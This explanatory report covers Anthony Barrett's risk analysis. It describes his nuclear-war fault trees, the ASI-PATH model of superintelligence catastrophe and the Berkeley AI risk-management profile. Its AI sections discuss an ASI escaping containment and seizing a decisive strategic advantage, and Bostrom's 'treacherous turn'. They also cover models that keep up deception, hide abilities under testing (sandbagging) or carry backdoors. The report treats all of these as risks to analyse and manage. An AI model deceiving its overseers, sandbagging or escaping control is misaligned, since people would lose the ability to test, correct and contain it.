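# Anthony Barrett on catastrophic-risk analysis and risk-management standards for general-purpose AI

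## Barrett's career and the risk methods behind the AI work

Anthony M. (Tony) Barrett is a risk analyst who studies global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that could seriously harm or destroy human civilization worldwide. His earlier papers concern nuclear war, asteroid impacts and how to choose among ways of reducing such risks. He then turned to artificial intelligence. He and Seth Baum modeled how a superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe, and he later worked on the Berkeley Profile, a set of risk-management guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI. Barrett did most of this work with co-authors. The methods come from engineering, where analysts have long had to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened, and are clearest in the nuclear papers.

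### Career

Barrett attended the doctoral programme in Engineering and Public Policy at Carnegie Mellon University. He met Baum at the 2010 annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, and in 2011 the two founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonprofit think tank. Baum recalls in GCRI's *Meet The Team Tuesdays* that both wanted to make a career of the subject and compared many existing organisations before starting their own.

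Barrett wrote *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016), on accidental US-Russian war, for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. He later left his post as GCRI's director of research to become a senior technical advisor at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, as Baum announced in an undated notice, *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*. Barrett's October 2023 slides, *Future Proof?*, list him as a visiting scholar at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and a senior policy analyst at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In June 2025, Barrett, Newman and colleagues published a version of the Berkeley Profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. An undated Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Anthony M. Barrett*, also lists him as a visiting scholar at Berkeley, based in Washington, D.C.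 These sources do not establish where he works in 2026.

### Fault trees and a war that starts by mistake

The United States and Russia have never fought a nuclear war, so analysts can't estimate how likely one is by counting past cases. Engineers have the same problem with reactor accidents, and they handle it by breaking an accident into smaller failures whose frequency they can estimate, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that the nuclear power and spaceflight industries have embraced the method, but that applying it to nuclear deterrence is much harder.

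The main tool is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome down to the events and conditions that could produce it. Logic gates connect the levels of the tree. The event above an AND gate occurs only if every event below it occurs, while the event above an OR gate occurs if any one of them does.

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built such a tree for wars in which leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. They left out deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches. The causes of past false alarms include weather, a faulty computer chip, wild animals and a training tape loaded at the wrong time.

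The tree follows the American warning procedure. When one sensor system detects a possible launch, operators hold a Missile Display Conference and investigate. If a second, separate sensor system also detects one, the North American Aerospace Defense Command calls a Threat Assessment Conference. If its officers then have high confidence that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and bring in the president. The president must decide whether to launch before incoming warheads make a coordinated response impossible. Each year between 1977 and 1983, the United States had 43 to 255 first-level alarms and either zero or two second-level alarms. It has had no known third-level alarms. Russia has had one rough equivalent, in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a submarine-launched missile and Russian leaders chose not to respond.

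The tree's top event is an inadvertent launch. An OR gate joins two branches, one for periods of low tension and one for crises. In the low-tension branch, an AND gate requires a second-level alarm, its promotion to the third level, and a decision to launch. The crisis branch has the same three requirements, but a first-level alarm can also count as serious if operators fail to explain it in time. A nuclear terrorist attack that resembles a missile strike can also be an input to either branch.

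To put numbers on this, Barrett and his co-authors treat false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that alarms arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is x per year, the probability of at least one alarm in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). Each alarm must then meet several conditions before it leads to war, so they multiply its rate by the probability of each condition at an AND gate. At an OR gate they add the rates of the separate paths:

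x = Σᵢ (xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …)

Suppose alarms arrive twice a year, officers promote one in 50, and leaders would launch in response to one in four of those. That path contributes 2 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.01 launches a year. If a second path contributes 0.005, the total is 0.015 a year, or about one launch every 67 years.

One of the conditions is time. If operators take y minutes on average to explain an alarm, and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y). The most likely value of y is 3.5 minutes. For land-based missiles heading to Russia during a crisis, the most likely value of w is 16 minutes, so the chance is about 1 percent. For missiles from a submarine close to the coast, w is near zero, so almost every alarm is still unexplained at the deadline.

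### Estimating something that has never happened

No leader has ever launched nuclear missiles because of a false alarm, but the tree must include a probability for that event. The authors start from a uniform prior, which treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and update it on the n occasions when the event could have happened but did not. This gives the distribution f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, whose mean is 1/(n + 2).

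The estimate is small when the record is long and very large when it is short. In *Appendix and Supplement*, the article's online supplement, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) set n = 1 for launch decisions in calm times, counting only the Norwegian rocket incident, so the average chance that leaders launch is one in three. For a crisis they found no applicable case and set n = 0, which gives one in two. These figures reflect a lack of data more than evidence about how presidents behave.

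They also strongly influence the result, as a rough calculation shows using averages in place of the model's random sampling. Second-level alarms averaged six in seven years for each country, or about 1.7 a year for the two together. Barrett and his coauthors assume the same systems were in place for 37 years, which makes 63 alarms. If none led to a third-level alert, the estimated chance of promotion is 1/65, and the low-tension branch comes to 1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3, or about 0.009 a year. Halving the alarm rate also halves the number of alarms in the record, which nearly doubles the estimated chance of promotion, so the result hardly changes. Barrett and his coauthors found a milder version of this effect when they varied the alarm rate in the full model. The low-tension estimate therefore depends much more on the length of the record and the choice of prior than on how often sensors fail. The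 zero-event formula for promotions also does not fit easily with treating the 1995 rocket as a third-level alert. Counting it as one promotion would roughly double the estimated chance of promotion.

### What the nuclear model found

The authors ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range. In their base case, "Danger Calm", leaders might believe a false alarm even when relations are good. In this case, the mean annual probability of inadvertent war was 0.02 and the median 0.009, with a 90 percent interval from 0.0002 to 0.07. The mean is more than twice the median because a minority of runs produced very high values. In the "Safe Calm" case, where only a crisis could lead to a launch, the mean was 0.01 and the median 0.003.

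They then tested two remedies. The first is for each country to keep its missile submarines far from the other's coast, which allows more time for a decision. The second, proposed by the arms-control analyst Pavel Podvig, is to take forces off high alert part of the time without revealing when.

| Median annual probability | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.005 | 0.001 |
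| Both move their submarines away | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country at lowered alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both at lowered alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

These figures come from the June 2013 preprint. The final article moved many model details to the supplement but kept the same means, medians, intervals and reductions, as the journal's Russian translation shows.

Barrett and colleagues offer one statistical test of their estimates. Given 37 years without such a war, a model with a mean above 0.08 a year would fail at the 95 percent level, and theirs passes. They concede that this is a weak test, since many readers would find even 8 percent a year implausible. The alarm data are from 1977 to 1983, because the American command stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. The model also assumes that Russian warning systems behave like American ones. Some inputs are probably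 too high, but the tree leaves out many ways the systems could fail, which tends to make the estimates too low. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and overall trends.

That advice suits the remedies better than the headline number. Longer decision times help under both sets of assumptions, and the structure of the tree shows why. Even so, Barrett and his coauthors warn that a country could exploit a promise to keep submarines away in order to launch a surprise attack. Barrett later returned to the subject in a broader paper, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018).

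### Integrated assessment

A model of one risk can rank the ways to reduce that risk, but it can't help a funder choose between submarine diplomacy and asteroid telescopes, which address different risks. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) call for a single study of all global catastrophic risks. It would identify the risks, estimate their size, and assess which actions could reduce them and by how much.

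Their main reason is that the same remedy can address several risks. Nuclear war, an asteroid impact and a large volcanic eruption could each block sunlight and ruin harvests, so food stockpiles would help after any of them. An analyst who looks at asteroids alone will undervalue the stockpile. An action can also reduce some risks while increasing another. A superintelligent AI might cause a catastrophe, but a safe one might prevent others, so the case for building it depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it. The biggest risk is not always the best place to spend money, because the available actions may be expensive or barely work.

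Baum and Barrett start from an ethics that counts the welfare of future people equally with that of people alive now. Earth may remain habitable for about a billion years, so on this view the loss from a permanent collapse is astronomically large and possibly infinite. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis handles infinite values poorly, so they treat all global catastrophes as equally bad. Severity then cancels out, and comparisons depend only on probability and cost. Choosing actions becomes a knapsack problem, which means picking the set of items that gives the most value within a fixed budget.

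Treating all catastrophes as equally bad is a large simplification, as they acknowledge, since a disaster from which civilization recovers is very different from extinction. A practical difficulty is that no single, well-funded body is responsible for reducing every catastrophic risk. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, points out that the actual decision makers have limited budgets and competing aims. Barrett answers that a credible comparison could still shift some money, for instance between government programmes. Barrett would begin with a shallow model of all the risks and add detail where more research would be most useful.

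### What research is worth

Research can be compared by its value of information, which is the most that a decision maker should pay for it to reduce uncertainty before a decision. Economists usually calculate this value in money, which for deadly risks means putting a price on lives. Barrett thinks this may be inappropriate for global catastrophes, where published estimates of the value of prevention run from $10 billion to infinity. The 2017 paper, which Barrett wrote alone, uses risk reduction per dollar instead. It sets the limit on research spending at the point where the whole package, including the research, reduces risk by the same amount per dollar as the best option without research.

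Let R be the amount by which the best option lowers the annual probability of global catastrophe, and c its cost. The subscripts b and a stand for before and after research, and E for the average over all simulated possibilities. Then:

value of research = E[ c_b × (R_a / R_b) − c_a ]

If an option costs $10 billion, research might find a better way to carry it out that raises the expected risk reduction by half at the same cost. The formula gives 10 × 1.5 − 10 = 5, so that research is worth up to $5 billion. At that price, the buyer spends $15 billion in total for 1.5 times the risk reduction, which is the same cost per unit of risk reduction as before.

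The research in this example changes what the buyer does, which matters because in standard decision analysis, information that cannot alter a choice has no value. Good and bad surprises about a fixed option balance out on average. Barrett argues that under his formula, research can have value even when the same option is expected to remain the best, if the research is cheap and narrows the uncertainty enough. This claim is hard to reconcile with the standard theory.

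Barrett's illustration compares two projects. One tracks and deflects asteroids for 30 years at $250 million a year, or $7.5 billion in total. The other stores a year of cheap food for seven billion people at 70 cents a day each, or about $1,800 billion in total. Tracking helps only against asteroids that telescopes can see, while stored food helps after those impacts, after impacts by dark comets that telescopes miss, and after nuclear war. Barrett assumes that each project removes between 10 and 90 percent of each risk it addresses.

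If the analysis includes nuclear war, each billion dollars spent on food lowers the annual probability of catastrophe by about 100 in a billion, compared with 40 in a billion for tracking. If it excludes nuclear war, the figure for food drops to 2 in a billion, and tracking lowers the probability much more per dollar. Perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty, is worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it.

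The reversal depends on the probability of nuclear war, for which Barrett's 2017 paper uses a simple range with a most likely value of 0.0001 a year and a mean near 0.0004. The 2013 model had a mean of 0.02, about 50 times higher, but that figure includes any launch in response to a false alarm, while the 2017 figure covers only wars large enough to be a global catastrophe. Barrett does not work out how to convert one to the other. Under the 2017 paper's other assumptions, food beats tracking on average once the annual probability of nuclear war passes roughly 0.00013. The 2017 mean is only about three times that, so the ranking is less secure than it looks if Barrett's range is right, and very secure if the 2013 estimate is closer.

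The derivation of the formula also has a weakness, based on this report's check of the algebra rather than a published critique. Barrett begins with the expected value of risk reduction divided by cost, which is an average of ratios. He then replaces it with a ratio of averages, arguing that the operations are linear and that cost and risk reduction are uncorrelated. But division is not linear, so the step is only an approximation, and it gets worse as costs become more uncertain. For example, if an option removes one unit of risk and costs either $5 billion or $15 billion with equal chance, the average of the ratios is 0.133 units per billion dollars, while the ratio of the averages is 0.1.

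The problem is larger in the asteroid and food case. Each project has a fixed price, but the cost used in the calculation depends on which project is chosen. With nuclear war included, perfect information would favour food in about 80 percent of the simulated runs and tracking in the rest, so the cost switches between $1,800 billion and $7.5 billion depending on which project reduces risk at lower cost. Cost and risk reduction are then clearly correlated. Putting averages into the intermediate line of the derivation values research in the hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas Barrett got $2 billion by evaluating the final formula run by run. Neither dollar figure is very reliable, and Barrett presents the example only as a highly idealized one. The reversal between food and tracking follows from the cost-effectiveness figures alone, so it does not depend on the formula.

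## A fault-tree model of superintelligence catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents ASI-PATH, a fault tree for catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Barrett's nuclear model could start from a record of false alarms, but no such record exists for ASI. Barrett and Baum took the tree's structure from published arguments, drawing heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a 2015 survey of proposed safeguards by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy.

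The tree covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a seed AI, an AI able to improve its own software or hardware. Each improved version then makes a more intelligent one, a process called a takeoff. If the takeoff produces an ASI, the ASI may gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to take complete control of the world. The ASI then uses that advantage in a way that causes a global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

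### Six conditions

An AND gate at the top of the tree joins two events: an ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Each event has three conditions beneath it, also under AND gates, so a catastrophe needs all six:

1. Takeoff to superintelligence is possible. Some researchers doubt that humans can build even a human-level AI, or that such an AI could go on to build better ones.
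2. Humans build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails. Containment is any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, either by limiting the takeoff or by restricting the ASI that results.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe. Some authors expect very intelligent minds to become cooperative. Others disagree, including Steve Omohundro, who argues that almost any simple goal could be dangerous. An AI whose only goal is to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to play it better.
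6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely. Bostrom argues that nothing could, once it has the advantage.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities to these conditions, so the ones here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the probabilities, in the order of the list, are 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and each assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Their product is about 0.08. Halving any one of them halves the product to about 0.04. A funder would therefore look for the condition whose probability is cheapest to halve, which may not be the condition that looks most alarming.

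### Routes to a seed AI

Developers could satisfy the second condition in several ways. One is whole brain emulation, which requires them to scan a human brain, translate the scan into a digital model and run it. The others are AIs of novel design:

- an artificial general intelligence, roughly as capable as a human in all respects, which might also emerge from a network of AIs
- a "self-improvement specialist", which is below human level at most things but very good at coding and AI research
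- a neuromorphic AI, which copies part of the human brain, perhaps without human motivations

Catch-all nodes cover any other design.

Because these routes are alternatives, blocking one only partly reduces the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are two independent routes and each has a 0.29 chance of producing a seed AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.5, as in the example above. Closing one route lowers that chance to 0.29, and the total risk falls from 0.08 to about 0.05. The risk falls by less if researchers on the closed route move to the other one.

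The self-improvement specialist is the branch closest to current events. The best evidence on it is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also measured AI that helps human researchers, not AI that improves itself like the seed AI in the tree.

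### Takeoff and containment

Barrett and Baum distinguish hard takeoffs, which are too fast for people to intervene, from soft takeoffs, which are slow enough that they can. Either kind could come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software, so there are six ways for limits on takeoff to fail. Some researchers argue that a seed AI built early would take off more slowly, because the computers and programming tools of the time would limit it. But building it early leaves less time to learn how to make its goals safe.

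If a takeoff produces an ASI, the remaining safeguard is to contain it. This fails if the developers use no containment or if the ASI escapes. Barrett and Baum give two conflicting accounts of how this safeguard combines with takeoff limits. They first write that containment fails if either takeoff limits or superintelligence containment fails. In the next sentence, they write that an ASI gains its advantage if a seed AI takes off and the resulting ASI is not contained.

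The second version fits their definition of containment, because either safeguard alone would deny the AI a decisive advantage. If the two safeguards fail independently, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, containment fails with a probability of 0.3 under an AND gate and 0.8 under an OR gate.

### Safe goals and the "AND/OR?" gates

The branch on human attempts to make the AI's goals safe is the most tentative part of the tree, and Barrett and Baum draw it in two ways. The first groups attempts by school of thought. Some researchers want developers to prove mathematically, before launch, that safety measures such as stable goals will work. Others would train the AI toward safe goals as it grows, somewhat as parents raise a child, which is possible only in a soft takeoff. A third group covers everything else. In each group, people may never make the attempt, or it may fail because the theory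 is wrong, the implementation has an error, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each of these five failures can happen before or during takeoff, which makes 30 across the three groups.

The second version lists the safety measures themselves. Before launch, developers might give the AI safe goals, make its goals stable, leave it open to later training, or build in some other safeguard. They might also take measures during takeoff. Nobody knows whether one measure would be enough or all of them are necessary, so Barrett and Baum connect them with gates labelled "AND/OR?".

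If measures before launch or measures during takeoff would be enough on their own, both must fail for the goals to become unsafe, so the gate is an AND. If safety requires both, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, so the gate is an OR. Similarly, safe goals may be useless if they are not stable.

Suppose two independent failures have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. Their combined probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 under AND and 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7 under OR. Replacing the 0.5 for human attempts in the six-condition example with these figures gives a total risk of about 0.03 under AND and 0.11 under OR. The gap widens as measures are added. Four measures that each fail with probability 0.4 have a combined probability of 0.03 under AND and 0.87 under OR.

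An analyst could assign a probability to each version of the gate and average the results, as Barrett and Baum suggest. But when the results differ this much, finding out which gate is right would be more useful than refining the individual failure rates.

### Five interventions

Barrett and Baum add five interventions to the tree. Arrows run from each one to the events it could make less likely.

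| Intervention | Events it affects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards that steer or stop risky projects | Each route to a seed AI; the creation of an ASI without containment | Boards may miss secret or foreign projects |
| Support for safety research | All 30 failures of human attempts at safe goals | Supporters must know which research lowers the risk |
| Enhancement of human abilities | The three kinds of soft takeoff | The technology may come too late, and enhanced people might build an unsafe ASI |
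| Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI | An ASI's escape from containment | Even very good restrictions may not hold an ASI |
| AIs that restrain other AIs | An ASI's escape from containment | The restraining AIs need both the ability and the motivation |

Each event has its own arrow because an intervention can work better on some events than on others. A review board might work well for brain-inspired AI, which could need a large dedicated project, but badly for a network of AIs that grows out of the internet. Human enhancement has no arrow to hard takeoff, which would be too fast even for enhanced people.

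Throughout the tree, Barrett and Baum assume that humanity's loss of control to an ASI is not in itself a catastrophe. They do not endorse this view, but adopt it because much of the literature does. If loss of control does count as a catastrophe, the last three conditions no longer matter, and the risk in the worked example rises from 0.08 to 0.2.

### Putting numbers into the tree

A follow-up paper, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017), provided the first numbers. It used the tree to compare the views of Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who disagree about three of the six conditions.

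On containment, Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough. Goertzel expects an AI with bad values to reveal them before it learns to hide them. On human attempts to give an AI safe goals, Bostrom thinks human values are very hard to instill, while Goertzel thinks they are only somewhat harder to learn than other complex things. On whether an AI would correct its own goals, Bostrom expects it to protect the goals it has, while Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on shared values, which might or might not suit humans.

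Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability and weighted the two experts by how convincing they found each argument. They set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
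| Probability of catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.1 | |

With these weights, the combined probability is about 0.25. Equal weights give 0.26.

Baum and colleagues observe that even 0.1 is extremely high, so the two experts seem to agree that the risk is major. That agreement depends heavily on the method, because Baum and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves, with little effort by their own account, and set three conditions to 1, which raises every result. They think the creation of a seed AI is far from guaranteed, so 0.25 is probably too high, perhaps by orders of magnitude. They concede that other positions could put the probability almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

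The table is more useful for showing where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree. Bostrom's total is about five times Goertzel's, but containment accounts for a factor of only 1.2, compared with 2.25 for human attempts and 1.9 for self-correction. Baum and colleagues gave the treacherous turn little weight partly because the AIs of 2017 could not sustain a web of lies. That reason is weaker now that there is evidence, cited in Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), of models that kept up deceptive behaviour 85 percent of the time. But giving Bostrom all the weight on this point raises the combined figure only to 0.30, because Baum and colleagues had assigned the two experts such similar values for containment.

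They also used the tree to examine confinement. Strong confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may cut the AI off from the people and data that could teach it human values. If confinement lowers the chance of containment failure from 0.5 to 0.4 but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.5, their product stays at 0.2 and the risk is no lower. In terms of the tree, Bostrom, who has favoured isolating such a project, emphasises containment, while Goertzel, who has favoured openness, emphasises safe goals. Nobody has measured how strongly confinement affects either condition.

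### Managing research and development

In the companion chapter *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, Barrett and Baum (2017) shift their focus from the AI to the people developing it. They describe the risk as a race in which society must develop safety measures before it develops ASI. This is a harsher picture than the six-condition tree, where containment or deterrence could still prevent a catastrophe if safety research failed.

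An analyst of this race needs probabilities for when each side will finish. Barrett and Baum propose event trees, which start from an event or the present state of the world and branch forward into possible outcomes. One of their trees has a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which a breakthrough might occur.

As an invented example of how timing matters, suppose ASI arrives in the first, second or third decade from now with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the chance that safety measures are ready is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 in those decades. The chance that ASI arrives before safety measures are ready is (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.46. If ASI arrives a decade later, and safety measures have a 0.9 chance of being ready by the fourth decade, that probability falls to 0.23. If the delay also set safety research back by a decade, the probability would stay at 0.46.

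Since no data exist for most of these inputs, the numbers must come from experts, whose forecasts about AI have often been wrong. Barrett and Baum therefore recommend some rules:

- Ask for a probability distribution instead of a single date.
- Ask ASI experts which steps lie on the way to ASI, and ask forecasting experts how long such steps usually take.
- Include intermediate steps, so that events can test the forecast before the end.

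An analyst can combine experts' answers by treating each judgment as a number of successes in a number of trials. Pooling one expert's 1 in 10 with another's 6 in 20 gives 7 in 30, or 0.23. The analyst can give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Barrett and Baum warn against combining experts whose basic assumptions differ, because the average hides the disagreement. By that reasoning, the separate figures of 0.51 for Bostrom and 0.1 for Goertzel are more informative than the combined 0.25.

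The chapter covers three policy options:

- Governments and companies could regulate risky research. This may be expensive and may obstruct harmless work, and projects could continue wherever the rules do not apply.
- Security agencies could act covertly against dangerous projects. This might slow them for a while, but it could also provoke a public backlash, make project leaders more determined and encourage them to hide.
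- Governments, companies and foundations could fund safety research. Researchers disagree about which approach to fund, and the work may still take longer than ASI does.

To compare these options, Barrett and Baum propose cost-effectiveness analysis, as Barrett did for asteroids and food stockpiles. The analysis would look for the cheapest way to avoid an ASI catastrophe, without setting a value on preventing extinction. On this basis, they suggest that safety research could be more cost-effective than a worldwide ban on ASI development.

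Barrett and Baum hoped to avoid putting a value on preventing extinction, but their method still requires a value for the benefits of ASI, because they count the loss of those benefits as part of the cost of a ban. They write that the value of solving society's problems could be at least as large as the value of preventing extinction.

### Objections

Multiplying the probabilities of the six conditions works only if each probability takes the earlier conditions into account, and one cause can defeat several safeguards. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless. Containment and goal safety each fail with probability 0.1 for a careful developer and 0.9 for a careless one. Each safeguard fails half the time on average, so multiplying these averages gives a 0.25 chance that both fail. The correct figure is 0.41, because the failures cluster among careless developers.

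*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes advantages of these networks but cautions that experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities for them. ASI-PATH could develop in this direction, since the diagrams Barrett and Baum use for interventions are Bayesian networks with decisions added.

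Another objection is that the tree may omit the pathway that actually leads to catastrophe. Fault trees suit reactors because engineers can specify most failures in advance, but Jackson and colleagues argue that they can't do so for AI systems with general abilities in open-ended settings. Barrett and Baum respond that ASI risk, like other technological risks, still involves people interacting with technology they develop. Their catch-all nodes leave room for unexpected pathways, although nobody has a good way to estimate the probabilities of those nodes.

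Some of the gaps are deliberate, because the tree covers only a takeover by a self-improving AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites ASI-PATH as earlier work and provides flowcharts for a wider set of six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and geopolitical conflict. One flowchart traces a gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces human workers until people can't afford to meet their basic needs. This path falls outside ASI-PATH because it involves no single seed AI or takeoff. Chin gives no probabilities either, and each flowchart follows only one example scenario, whereas Barrett and Baum's gates specify how probabilities would combine if someone had them.

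The lack of data is the hardest problem. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance, which a single probability hides. An expert who says 0.25 may have solid evidence that catastrophe is three times less likely than safety, or may have almost no evidence either way. The combined 0.25 from Baum and colleagues is much closer to the second case. Lohn would ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. This would show how much they don't know, but they would still have to express it in numbers.

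Barrett and Baum reply that an analysis can be worth doing even if it gives no reliable numbers. They argue, drawing on the wider risk-analysis literature, that the main benefit is often the structured thinking and better communication that a model requires. The reply is convincing for the fault tree, which separates disputes that people easily confuse and shows that confinement could improve one condition and worsen another. It is less convincing for cost-effectiveness analysis, which can't rank review boards against safety research without at least rough estimates of how much each reduces the risk.

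## The Berkeley risk-management profile for general-purpose AI

AI developers have to decide whether to train and release each new model, usually without reliable estimates of the harm it could do. Barrett's work at Berkeley gives them a procedure for that decision. The procedure relies less on calculated probabilities than the models of nuclear war and superintelligence did, and more on what developers check, write down and commit to in advance.

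### The NIST framework

Barrett and his co-authors built the procedure on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. NIST is a government agency that writes technical standards and guidance. The framework is voluntary, and it divides risk management into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, roles and responsibilities.
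- Map: identify a system's risks in the setting where people will use it.
- Measure: assess how safe, secure, fair and otherwise trustworthy the system is.
- Manage: decide which risks to reduce, avoid or accept, and in what order.

Each function has numbered subcategories, such as Map 1.5, and NIST suggests ways to carry them out in a companion Playbook.

Under Map 1.5, NIST leaves each organisation to determine and document its own risk tolerance, and sets no acceptable level itself. The closest it comes to a limit is advising developers to stop work safely where "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. NIST attaches no probability or number of deaths to that phrase.

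Much of the framework is general because it applies to AI systems of every kind. A profile adapts it to one industry or technology by identifying the most relevant subcategories and adding detail.

### What Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to add

While NIST was still drafting the framework, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) proposed additions on four subjects in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, written as text the agency could insert. They assumed that NIST might not have the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risks. To make adoption easy, they offered small, separable pieces that would not impose unreasonable costs and would stay usable for about ten years.

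To identify foreseeable misuse, Barrett and his colleagues borrowed a method from software security, where teams write "abuse cases" alongside a program's intended uses. A developer would list malicious and accidental misuses at every major stage, from planning to decommissioning, and review the list at least once a year. For each misuse, the developer would note whether someone could be attacking the AI system or using it to attack someone else.

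Barrett and his coauthors took NIST's scale for rating the impact of information-security failures and added factors that could make the consequences catastrophic for society. They also wanted developers to identify and reduce harms to human rights, and to report risk factors and incidents to users and others. They recommended a profile for general-purpose AI for later versions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

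The framework that NIST released covers some of the same ground, but in much more general terms.

| Request in 2022 | NIST's wording in January 2023 |
|---|---|
| Identify foreseeable misuse | Map 1.1 covers intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses and the negative impacts of uses, but does not mention misuse |
| Include catastrophic-risk factors | Map 5.1 covers the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, with no list of such factors |
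| Address human rights harms | Map 1.1 covers impacts on individuals, communities and society, but does not name human rights |
| Report risks and incidents | Govern 4.2 and 4.3 cover communicating about impacts, identifying incidents and sharing information |

This overlap does not show that NIST followed the 2022 proposals, because NIST had already mentioned catastrophic risks to society, and the need to align increasingly powerful AI, in a 2021 concept paper. The 2022 guidance reused ideas that Barrett's group had sent NIST in earlier submissions, so the group may have had some influence before 2022. But many others had also sent submissions, and similar wording can't establish whose comments NIST acted on.

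In a revision dated February 2023, a month after NIST released the framework, Barrett and his co-authors credited NIST with prompting developers to consider societal-scale risks. But they wrote that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance. They presented their own material as practices that a developer could use under the framework's Map 1.1 and Map 5.1.

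### Who the Berkeley Profile is for

The group then wrote the general-purpose AI profile. Version 1.0 of the Berkeley Profile came out in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. The group posted version 1.1 on the preprint server arXiv five months later. The Policy Lab at CITRIS, a University of California research institute, took part in the work. In *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, CITRIS calls version 1.1 the first annual update.

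The main changes in version 1.1 reflect newer concerns about testing. Barrett and colleagues expanded the coverage of models that hide their abilities during tests (sandbagging) and models that can tell when they are being tested. They also warned that developers may be unable to remove backdoors, hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

The Profile is mainly for developers of the largest and most capable models. It applies to open and closed models, and to models a company keeps for internal use, since employees or intruders could misuse those too. Evaluators, regulators, and developers who build products on someone else's model can also use parts of it. It does not cover small, single-purpose systems.

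General-purpose models need special treatment partly because many products rely on the same one. Suppose 100 hospitals use separately built software, and each program has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 programs fail on the same day is practically zero. If the programs all depend on one model, and a fault in that model causes the failures, the chance is 1 percent. Barrett and colleagues call failures of this kind correlated robustness failures.

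### Who does what

Under Govern 2.1, a company is responsible for a task if it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more of either than others in the supply chain. It is also responsible if it could develop that ability.

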